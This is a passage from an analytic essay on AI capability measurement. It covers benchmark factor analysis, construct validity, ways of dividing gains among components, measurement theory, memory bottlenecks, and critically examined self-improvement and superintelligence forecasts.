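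In a simpler and more informative calculation, Kearns predicted each score from model size, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. The average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained only about a quarter of it. Even a factor that closely followed size could be a real ability, just as strength is real even though adults can lift more than children partly because they are bigger.

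### Whether the general factor is weakening

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that AI systems are becoming less alike in what they do well. It bases this on separate analyses of each period of model development, using one benchmark of general knowledge, one of programming and two of mathematics.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
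| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to the paper, developers at first all built larger networks and trained them on more text, so their models improved at everything together. The factor weakened once developers began to specialise, for example in programming or in long chains of thought.

The fall from 92 to 64 per cent is large, but the last figure comes from four models, which the paper acknowledges is too few for its significance test. Its results for the previous period, with seven models and four tests, imply that unrelated scores would produce a first component of at least 64 per cent about one time in twenty. That would happen more often with four models, so the 64 per cent figure means little.

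A sounder comparison, with five benchmarks and seven models in each period, shows a smaller fall, from 92 per cent in the year to March 2024 to 77 per cent in the following six months. The paper attributes the fall to specialisation, on the grounds that release date can't explain much within such a short period.

Saturation could also explain it. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum, so it barely distinguishes between them. Suppose four benchmarks all measure the same single ability, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 12 points, the benchmarks correlate at 144 ÷ (144 + 16) = 0.9, and the first component accounts for 92.5 per cent of the variance. If the models bunch together so that the standard deviation of true ability is also 4 points, the correlation falls to 16 ÷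 (16 + 16) = 0.5 and the share to 62.5 per cent. These figures are close to the ones in the table, even though no model in the example has specialised.

The conditions for this were present. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two better-documented periods, and the later period was half as long, so its models had less time to diverge. The paper describes saturation as a problem for long-run comparisons but doesn't correct the shares for it. Specialisation may well have increased, but these shares would probably have fallen even if it hadn't.

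*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports that abilities trade off against one another once the general factor is removed, because seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative and their average is −0.24. These negative correlations are mostly a result of removing the factor. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. The remainders for each model must then add up to about zero. Five sets of remainders that add up to zero and vary equally will correlate at −0.25 on average, whether or not being good at one thing makes a model worse at another.

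### Extra factors that improve predictions

Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the table of benchmark data, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95 per cent of the corresponding random ones. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so by this rule the twelve benchmarks measure a single factor.

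The leaderboard includes four "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking tasks. Zhu wanted to know whether they measure something that academic tests miss. The rule kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. Zhu then hid each benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation in the economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement was small but clearly different from zero, and three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better on average.

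These predictions came from a linear method, which adds up weighted inputs. Tree learners, which sort models through a series of yes-or-no branches, predicted worse with the three factors than with the plain average, and this loss was larger than the linear method's gain. Tree learners also predicted worse than the linear method when both used only the average, probably because 96 configurations are too few for them. Their result is therefore likely less reliable, but the advantage of using several factors still depends on the prediction method.

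The two tests disagree because they require different amounts of evidence. A second factor has to exceed what random numbers would produce in a sample of 96, whereas any useful pattern beyond the average improves a prediction. Three factors also let the linear method give more weight to the benchmarks most like the hidden one, and when an economic benchmark was hidden, the other three were always among the remaining eleven. Zhu notes that hiding all four together would have been a sharper test.

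Better predictions also can't solve the problem of rotation. An ordinary linear method makes the same predictions from a knowledge factor and a reasoning factor as from a general factor and a contrast, because each pair contains the same information. The result shows that a single number leaves something out, but it doesn't identify the missing components.

Epoch AI's data hint at what a second component might contain. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those predicted from its position on their single capability scale. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies have optimised for different things. A second component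 of this kind would separate programming from vision, and would reflect companies' priorities more than a distinction between knowledge and reasoning.

### Why studies find one factor, three or eight

Published factor counts vary widely. Zhu cites two studies that found more than one factor. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023) found three, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2026) found eight.

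| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above 1, plus a target for total variance | 8 |

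The number of tests limits the number of factors. In the study with five tests, the first eigenvalue is 4.5 out of a possible 5, which leaves 0.5 for all the other components combined. So no second component could have reached an eigenvalue of 1, let alone the higher threshold from random data. With 44 tests, many more factors are possible.

The number of factors found also depends on the rule for choosing how many to keep. Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, is lenient when there are many tests and few models. Purely random scores for 60 models on 44 tests would typically produce more than a dozen such eigenvalues. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both kept one factor, while a criterion that rewards closeness of fit selected four.

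A larger sample lets weaker factors pass parallel analysis, because chance correlations between tests shrink as the number of models grows. The threshold for a second factor was 1.57 with Zhu's 96 configurations, but would be about 1.1 with Kearns's 4,395 models and 19 tests. Kearns's sample is less informative than its size suggests, though. When Ilić and Gignac used an earlier version of the same leaderboard in 2024, they removed redundant models and kept only 591 of 3,862.

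Finally, a factor can appear only if the battery contains several tests that reflect it. The 2023 study found factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The language modelling factor came from tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text. Zhu's leaderboard has no such tests, so it couldn't have produced that factor. Each count therefore depends on the models, tests and rules used, and none of them is the number of components in an AI system.

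Factor analysis also misses anything that doesn't vary. A car needs an engine to move, but having an engine can't explain why some cars are faster than others, because they all have one. Similarly, if every model in a sample had the same ability to combine facts, integration would not show up in the correlations, however much the scores depended on it.

### Whether tests measure what their names suggest

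Naming a factor "reasoning" assumes that the tests behind it measure reasoning, which is a question of construct validity. Kearns explains two traditional requirements, that tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and that they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more closely with each other than with a history quiz, the scores are not evidence of a mathematical ability separate from doing well on benchmarks.

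Developers often don't check. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks which found that only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity.

Ilić and Gignac tried to group benchmarks by human abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge and reading. Kearns reports that they couldn't find an acceptable fit and settled on one general factor, with a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. They preferred to call the general factor "achievement" because they found little evidence of fluid intelligence in the scores.

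Zhu's exploratory three-factor analysis doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning either. After adjustment for release date, the GPQA science questions load at 0.95 on a factor that Zhu labels academic knowledge, but so do a test of following instructions, at 0.86, and a test of reasoning about long documents, at 0.67. A test of broad factual knowledge loads at only 0.12 on that factor and at 0.69 on the factor for practical, work-like tasks. These groupings differ from what the tests' names suggest, but they may not hold up, because the sample is small and the retention rule rejected these extra factors.

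A test can also measure an unintended skill. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test of spatial working memory in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.631 in one version that showed the boxes only as images, and 0.989 when the same information also appeared as text. People's scores did not differ significantly between text and images. The image version evidently tested largely GPT-5's ability to read images.

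What a benchmark measures can change after its release, even if its questions stay the same. Zhu cites a study of sixty benchmarks that found nearly half were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be saturated. Once most models can answer nearly all the questions, the remaining differences in score may come from errors in the answer key or from formatting. Developers then introduce harder tests, so a comparison of factors from 2023 and 2026 usually involves different sets of tests as well as different models.

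Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. A model that has seen a reasoning problem can recall the answer, in which case the problem measures its knowledge rather than its reasoning. Kearns cites studies in which just changing the names in arithmetic problems, or rewording questions, changed scores considerably. Contamination can strengthen the general factor if models trained on more text have seen more of every benchmark, and weaken it if each developer's data includes a different benchmark.

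A ranking of models may not reveal benchmark contamination. Zhu mentions a price index for AI services, based on benchmark scores, that was recalculated without the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The order of the models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated annual change in price shifted by a factor of about 1.6.

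## When a gain can be divided among components, and when it cannot

Suppose a developer improves a model's knowledge and its reasoning, and the model's score on a test rises from 10 to 40. Correlations between benchmarks can't show how much of the 30-point gain came from each improvement, because they describe differences between systems. An experiment might show this, if the developer can make each improvement separately.

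The argument that a gain in capability cannot be divided among components starts from the factual claim that components interact, so the effect of improving one depends on the levels of the others. A component would then have a different effect for each combination of levels. Dividing the gain requires a single effect for each component, and these effects must add up to the total, so the argument concludes that no share of the gain belongs to any one component when components interact. Both steps need checking, because components may interact in some systems but not in others, and there are rules for dividing joint effects.

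### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1974) argued that it is absurd to split a man's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment. He gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be just as absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

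The effect of changing one component can be measured while the others are held fixed. A gardener can find out how much taller a kind of plant grows with extra water and the same fertiliser, but not how much of a plant's height is due to water and how much to fertiliser. Lewontin held that biologists should study the norm of reaction, a full table of the outcomes for every combination of genotype and environment. He plotted one from data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Many of the lines crossed, so the ranking of the chromosomes depended on the temperature.

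### Sharing out 30 points

The equivalent table for a model shows the model's score at each combination of component levels. In this table, the effects of knowledge and reasoning multiply, so improving either one doubles the score.

| | Weak reasoning | Strong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak knowledge | 10 | 20 |
| Strong knowledge | 20 | 40 |

Whether the developer improves knowledge or reasoning first, the first improvement adds 10 points and the second adds 20. No further experiment can show which order is the right one for dividing the gain, because the finished model is the same either way.

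In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Each member's share, called the Shapley value, is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. Here knowledge gets (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 15 points, and so does reasoning. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four reasonable conditions: the shares add up to the total, members who always add the same amount as each other get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

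Interaction therefore doesn't rule out a unique set of shares. But improving knowledge adds either 10 points or 20, so the 15 points are not the effect of any change the developer could make. Systems that work very differently can also have the same Shapley values.

| How the components combine | Neither improved | One improved | Both improved | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 10 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
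| They multiply | 10 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| The weaker one sets the score | 10 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
| The stronger one sets the score | 10 | 40 | 40 | 15 |

A developer who can make only one improvement will gain 15, 10, 0 or 30 points, depending on the row. In the third row, neither improvement produces a gain alone. In the last row, one improvement can fully replace the other, which is an extreme form of the substitution between training and search.

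The shares also depend on how the list divides the components. Suppose the improvement in reasoning consists of a better search method and a better way of checking answers, and each is useless without the other. Averaging over the six possible orders of the three parts gives knowledge 13.3 points and each part of reasoning 8.3. Reasoning's total rises from 15 to 16.7, although only the list has changed.

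GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 exploration games allow the same calculation with real figures. The model scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, a gain of 81.1 points. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter. The Shapley values are 22.9 points for effort and 58.2 for the harness, but someone who already uses the adapter should expect almost no gain from more effort, partly because scores can't go above 100.

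### Shares of the variation

Lewontin mainly criticized analysis of variance, a statistical method that addresses a question about a population instead of the question about one outcome. It divides the variance in a population's scores into a part for each cause and a part for their interaction. The result depends on which population the researcher studies.

Suppose that in the multiplying example, half of all models have strong knowledge and nine in ten have strong reasoning, independently of each other. Knowledge then accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, reasoning for 18 per cent and interaction for 2 per cent. If the proportions are swapped, reasoning accounts for the 80 per cent, although the components work in exactly the same way. The interaction looks negligible in both populations, yet it supplies a third of the gain from 10 to 40. Lewontin warned that studies of a restricted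 range usually underestimate interaction severely.

He also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. If only one model in ten has strong reasoning, and half have strong knowledge, the variance is about 53. Giving all of them strong reasoning raises it to 100, because strong knowledge then adds 20 points in every model instead of 10 in most of them.

A share of variance is also a poor guide to what an intervention would do. Even if genes account for all the variation in a trait within a population, a simple change in the environment may still alter the trait completely. Lewontin noted that otherwise inherited metabolic disorders would be incurable. Likewise, a component may be well worth improving even if it hardly varies among today's models.

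*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that it makes no sense to credit either genes or environment in a single case, but that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a population. It argues that analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring even that. In *“The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes” Revisited*, Taylor (2006) criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the distinction between effects and measurable factors. A difference in yield between two farms is an effect, while rainfall is a factor that might explain it. A difference in score between two companies' models is also an effect, and researchers still have to find out whether data, compute or something else produced it.

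### One set of results on three scales

Whether two components interact can depend on the scale used to measure performance. Suppose a model solves 50 per cent of problems with neither improvement, 75 per cent with either one alone, and 90 per cent with both. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Scale | Neither | One | Both | Both, if the effects added | Interaction |
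|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 50 | 75 | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Odds | 1 | 3 | 9 | 5 | +4 |

When the results are measured in percentage points, each improvement adds less if the other is already present. It adds the same amount in log-odds and more in odds. All three scales rank the results in the same order and contain the same information.

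Sometimes the purpose determines which scale to use. If a customer pays for each solved problem, percentage points are the right choice. If a job consists of ten such problems and one failure ruins it, the right measure is the chance of ten successes in a row. Assuming the successes are independent, this chance is 0.1 per cent with neither improvement, 5.6 per cent with one and 34.9 per cent with both. Adding the two separate gains to the baseline would give only about 11 per cent, so the improvements reinforce each other strongly for this job.

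When components multiply, taking logarithms removes the interaction between them, as in the calculation that attributed 38 per cent of past progress in language models to algorithms. But some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the results. If the weaker component determines the score, two improvements can each have no effect alone but a large effect together. Rescaling can't remove this interaction, because the separate effects stay at zero and the combined effect stays positive. It also can't remove the interaction produced by an improvement that helps weak models and harms strong ones.

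### Whether ability has a natural scale

If capability had a natural unit, as length does, nobody would need to choose between these scales. The psychologist Joel Michell argued in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000) that researchers who measure mental abilities assume they are quantities and have never seriously tested the assumption. In the traditional sense, measuring something means finding out how many units it contains, which is possible only if amounts of it can add up. Order alone isn't enough for this. For example, scratching minerals against one another ranks them by hardness but doesn't show whether the steps between them are equal.

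Michell thought psychologists had avoided the issue by adopting S. S. Stevens's definition of measurement, under which any assignment of numerals according to a rule counts as measurement. He called their field pathological because they had accepted a basic hypothesis without testing it and then disguised the omission.

The hypothesis has consequences that researchers can test using only the order of results. The theory of conjoint measurement states when two factors could have additive effects on some scale. One of its conditions, double cancellation, needs at least three levels of each factor. Take three models with abilities a, b and c, and let s, m and l be the effects of short, medium and long thinking times. Suppose that model A with a medium time outscores B with a short one, and B with a long time outscores C with a medium one. If the effects add, then

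a + m > b + s

b + l > c + m

Adding the two lines and cancelling b and m gives

a + l > c + s

so A with a long time must outscore C with a short one. If it doesn't, the effects of model and thinking time don't add on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that Michell's criticism applies to older theories of testing but not to item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer to each question. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

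log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

Ability and difficulty don't interact here. Raising ability by 1.10 triples the odds of success on every question. If two improvements each raised a model's ability by that amount, its success rate on a question it used to get right half the time would be 75 per cent with one and 90 per cent with both, as in the example above. In other versions, ability affects the odds more on some questions than on others, so there is interaction again.

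Researchers regularly reject such models for not fitting the data. Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that a poor fit doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The ability may not be a quantity, the questions may depend on several abilities, or the curve that relates ability to success may have the wrong shape. They consider this normal, since scientists never test a hypothesis entirely on its own. They also deny that a real, quantitative ability must have additive effects. If a question leads some clever people to an overcomplicated answer, it may be harder than another question for them but easier than that question for everyone else. It could still be informative about ability.

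Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that a good fit proves little, because test designers drop the questions that fit badly and because data from an attribute that has only an order can fit too. He added that the model gets its distances between people from the shape the researcher assumes for the random errors. If chance played no part, a correct answer would show only that someone's ability at least matched the question's difficulty. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) grants that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically yield conjoint measurement, but maintains that it could in principle. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science*, concluded that no one had yet seriously tested whether the attributes in item response models are quantitative.

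Michell has the stronger argument about the choice of scale. Log-odds are convenient, and under the Rasch model they remove interaction, but that is a reason to prefer them only if something besides the model's fit to the data supports its curve.

Michell later argued that abilities are merely ordinal by nature. Michell's reason, as Larroulet Philippi explains in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed*, is that moving from easy to moderately hard mathematics takes different knowledge and strategies from moving on to very hard mathematics, so neither step is larger than the other. But this account also makes abilities less than ordinal, because two people can each solve problems that the other can't, and then neither has more of the ability. Larroulet Philippi replies that psychologists can treat an ability as a hidden cause of what people can do, rather than as the collection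 of things they can do. Scientists took centuries to learn to measure temperature, and psychologists may yet learn to measure abilities, though the optimists still have a lot to show.

This defence is harder to use when capability means what a system can do on a stated range of tasks, because that is a collection. If two models each solve tasks the other can't, they can't be ranked until someone decides how much each task counts. Anyone who wants a natural unit has to propose a general ability that underlies performance on all the tasks. Benchmark scores can't single one out, because rotating the factors in a factor analysis gives other descriptions that fit the scores equally well.

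### Small changes and loosely connected parts

A developer can still learn a great deal by changing one thing at a time. If performance varies smoothly, the separate effects of small changes nearly add up to their combined effect. In the multiplying example, improving both components by 1 per cent raises the score from 10 to 10.201. Each improvement alone would add 0.1, so the joint effect is only 0.001, or about half a per cent of the gain. When both components double, the joint effect is a third of the gain. If the weaker component sets the score and the two are equal, even a small gain can't be divided this way, because improving either component alone has no effect.

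Lewontin anticipated this defence. He argued that someone who justifies an additive approximation because it describes a system near its present state can't then use it to predict what happens far from that state. He gave a similar answer to people who assume additivity because a study found little interaction, since the study may have covered too narrow a range to find more.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives a reason to think that some systems can be divided into parts. Simon imagined a perfectly insulated building in which good but imperfect walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, then after several hours the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Simon called such a system nearly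 decomposable. Its parts behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only through some overall quantity, such as a room's average temperature. In the table of influences between its parts, a nearly decomposable system needs only small numbers where Ashby's completely reducible systems have blocks of zeros.

Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems have this property, but he thought it common in nature, partly because complex things evolve faster from stable parts. He compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Hora builds his from subassemblies of about ten pieces and loses little work when the telephone interrupts him, while Tempus uses no subassemblies and has to start again every time. Simon also saw that our view may be biased, because we may fail to observe or understand complex systems without this structure.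 *Simon on complexity* (2013) judges his account of social systems significantly incomplete in light of later complexity theory.

A model and its harness fit Simon's description fairly well over a short period. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during a session, so an engineer can test whether the memory store saves and returns text correctly without knowing anything about the parameters. Over months, the model and harness become harder to separate. For instance, OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and those models do much worse in a harness that discards it.

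The parts of a nearly decomposable system are loosely connected, so an engineer can work on one without studying every detail of the others. This doesn't make it possible to divide the credit among them. Hora can build and repair each subassembly of a watch separately, but a watch that is missing an essential one doesn't tell the time, and nobody could say what percentage of the timekeeping each one provides.

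### When a percentage is justified

A statement such as "reasoning produced 40 per cent of the gain" is justified if the components' effects add across the whole range of the change, on a scale that someone has a reason to use other than making them add. Two bricklayers' work can be divided this way if what matters is the number of bricks in the wall. The gain from two improvements to a model can be divided if a customer pays per solved problem and each improvement adds the same number of solved problems whether or not the other is present. When effects multiply, logarithms give each component a share of the overall ratio, which is useful to someone who cares about ratios, but they don't give it a share of the gain in points.

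A Shapley value can be calculated even when that condition doesn't hold. But it is a convention for dividing credit, much as partners might agree to split a profit, so a developer can't use it to decide what to improve next.

If the effects don't add, the developer needs a score for every combination of improvements. For two components, that means the scores with neither improvement, with each one alone, and with both. Ten components with two levels each have 1,024 combinations. Few developers could test them all, so they may just assume that the effects add. They can check this assumption for a planned combination with far fewer tests, by measuring its gain directly and comparing it with the sum of the separate gains.

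## What a decomposition says about which gains are achievable

People often use a list of components to make forecasts, such as that AI can't reach some goal until it gains a missing component, or that improving one component will let a system improve itself faster and faster. Both forecasts could be right even where there is no justified way to divide the credit for a gain among the components. But the first depends on whether one component can replace another, and the second depends on how large the returns to each improvement are. The list of knowledge, reasoning, compute and integration doesn't include either fact.

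### The bottleneck argument

A bottleneck argument about a component C runs as follows.

1. The system lacks C.
2. People use C to reach the goal.
3. Nothing else the system has can do the work that C does for people.
4. So the system won't reach the goal until it gains C.

Many versions of the argument merge the second and third premises into "the goal needs C". This hides the weakness of the third premise, because watching how people reach a goal is evidence only for the second.

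Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument about long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero in their framework. They call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck, since a system that can't keep learning has to relearn its context in every interaction. An employee who forgot everything overnight would be of little use on a long project unless they kept very good notes.

The same paper describes the equivalent of those notes, "capability contortions", which use a strength to make up for a weakness. Developers put entire codebases into a model's context window because the model can't learn them permanently, and they attach search tools because it can't reliably recall what it learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality. A search tool can find published facts, but it can't find what a customer said yesterday unless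 somebody recorded it. Long contexts take a lot of compute and can overload the model's attention, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the goal. If the goal is AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, the definition requires full marks for memory storage, so no workaround counts. The argument then shows only that a system must pass the memory tests to pass all the tests. If the goal is to finish a month's work on a piece of software, someone has to find out how much of it a system can do with workarounds.

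If the work produces 100,000 tokens of code, messages and results a day, a context window of a million tokens fills in ten days. Condensing each day's material to a tenth of its length makes the window last 100 days, but the system has to decide what to discard before it knows what will matter. This kind of workaround gets gradually worse as the task gets longer, rather than failing at a fixed point, and the rate depends on how well the system chooses what to keep.

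### Longer tasks and borrowed memory

METR's time horizon gives some evidence about how far models have got without better memory. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In its January 2026 table, METR listed GPT-5 at 214 minutes. By mid-2026 it estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released six months after GPT-5, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR corrected its method between these estimates, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, but the horizon more than tripled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 under either version of the method.

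A bottleneck that held back all long tasks should have prevented this. But METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and 16 hours is only two working days, while Hendrycks and colleagues had weeks in mind. A task that takes a person 16 hours may also fit into a single context window, because the horizon measures how long people take, not how long the model has to remember anything. Nobody seems to have published storage scores for the later models either, so they may no longer lack the component.

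There is some direct evidence against the claim that workarounds for missing long-term memory are expensive. ARC Prize spent $26,098 testing GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the exploration games of ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, and $17,332 in the harness that keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. On games that Astra solved in both, the second harness was about 3.7 times as fast. OpenAI found that the same two features cut GPT-5.6 Sol's output to a sixth. These workarounds cost less than doing without memory, but they might still cost more than a real long-term memory would, and a model playing a game needs memory only until the game ends.

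### Two loops

A component that helps to produce more of itself could matter more than its direct effect on performance suggests. Cotton-Barratt describes two such loops.

In the knowledge production loop, a system thinks or acts, observes what happens, and stores the result. The new knowledge improves its quick answers and often its thinking, so the next round can produce better knowledge. AlphaGo Zero trained this way, and every game it played against itself ended with a clear winner. Cotton-Barratt judged the language models of early 2025 a borderline case. They could learn from rankings of their own answers and from their own chains of thought, but they rarely got such clear feedback and had far more possibilities to search.

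In the fluid intelligence enhancement loop, a system uses its thinking to find better algorithms for thinking. This is closer to Good's intelligence explosion. Cotton-Barratt expects that a system might go round the knowledge loop many times before it finds one fundamental improvement to its algorithms. He also thinks the knowledge loop alone could transform society, even if no system reasons far better than people do.

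Research on human experts supports his emphasis on feedback. Kaj Sotala's survey *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites a comparison of professions in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Forecasters soon learn whether it rained, but analysts may never learn whether their judgments were right. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues similarly argue in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that AI reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covers the subject well and there is some way to check the answers.

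Both loops use compute without producing any. A system could try to get more by designing better chips, but manufacturing them takes much longer than changing software.

### Returns on reinvestment

Whether a self-improvement loop keeps going depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He introduces it by analogy with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron in Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite led on average to k more.

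If a gain of one unit leads to a further gain of k units, an initial gain of 10 grows to

10 × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

When k is below 1, this adds up to 10 ÷ (1 − k). The total is 20 if k is 0.5 and 100 if k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky sets out three positions on the value of k for machine intelligence, though he warns that k is only a metaphor here.

| Value of k | Name | Argument |
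|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fizzle | Most search problems need exponentially more compute for each equal step, and the easy discoveries run out |
| Just above 1 | Combustion | The world economy has reinvested its discoveries for decades and grown roughly exponentially, and any single AI would be small beside it |
| Well above 1 | Explosion | Our ancestors became much more capable without exponentially more evolution, and people have never been able to reinvest discoveries in their own brains, as an AI could |

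In the first position, a system that spends w units of work on itself gains log(w), then reinvests the gain. If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the first gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the gain only to 6.915, and further rounds barely change it.

The speed of growth depends on the length of each round as well as on k. In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. For machines with k at 1.1, the gain from each round doubles after about seven rounds, which takes a week if a round lasts a day and seven years if it lasts a year.

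A deeper problem with k is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Suppose four generations of machine score 10, 11, 12 and 13 on a test. Each gain is as large as the one before, so k is 1. On another scale, where each extra point doubles the value, the same machines score 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. Each gain is now twice the last, and k is 2. On a logarithmic scale, the gains shrink and k is below 1. Chalmers's version of the argument, which Yudkowsky quotes, has the same difficulty, since it depends on whether an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it designs. A researcher can avoid the problem by measuring something that has a unit, such as the months each generation needs to build the next.

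How algorithms and compute combine also affects whether a loop that improves only algorithms can continue. It can if better algorithms multiply the value of compute at every scale. But if they help only a developer with enough compute to exploit them, as in the extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues, the loop stops when compute runs short.

### Faster, more numerous or better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible outcomes into three forms of superintelligence, according to what would make a mind superhuman. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer. These forms and Cotton-Barratt's loops correspond only roughly to the informal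 components.

| Route | Main component raised | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge production loop | Knowledge | Unclear feedback, slow experiments, or no way to retain results |
| Fluid enhancement loop | Reasoning | Better algorithms become harder to find, or need more compute than is available |
| Speed superintelligence | Compute | Experiments, factories and people that keep their usual pace |
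| Collective superintelligence | Compute and integration | Problems that don't divide into separate pieces, and the cost of coordination |
| Quality superintelligence | Reasoning | Nobody knows which changes would produce it |

Bostrom's scheme has no separate form for knowledge. Cotton-Barratt's imagined model with the knowledge of a more advanced civilisation would be superhuman in practice but would fit none of the three forms. Bostrom also argued that each form could in time develop the technology to build the others. If so, lacking one would delay progress rather than block it permanently. This is the third premise of the bottleneck argument on a longer timescale.

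### Limits on prediction

Some critics believe that every route to greater capability has the same limit, because the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty builds up as one predicts further ahead, until more computing power makes no difference.

The mathematics behind this is sound for chaotic systems. Suppose a small error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Making the initial measurements 1,024 times as precise then extends useful forecasts by only ten doublings, or 20 days. Making them another 1,024 times as precise adds another 20 days, and neither more knowledge nor more compute changes this relationship.

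Sotala accepts the limit but doubts that people are close to it. In a large forecasting contest on world events, the best amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, these amateurs scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other contestants. They also predicted events 300 days away better than the others predicted events 100 days away. They spent only a few hours a day on this, so they can't have considered vastly more factors. Human mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, whereas a machine could handle many more and check its model against the results.

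This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters could do better. But it compares people with each other, so it doesn't show how much better than the best of them a forecaster could be. Sotala concludes that AI systems might become dominant within days or weeks, because he found nothing that sets a meaningful minimum time. His survey supports this only in the weak sense that he found no obstacle, which gives no reason to expect it to happen that quickly.

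### How one forecast fared

Forecasts based on components can be checked against later results. Ilić and Gignac (2024) described the scores of the language models of the time as achievement, with little sign of fluid intelligence. Someone who took the lack of fluid intelligence for a lasting bottleneck would have expected models to keep failing at puzzles that acquired knowledge can't solve.

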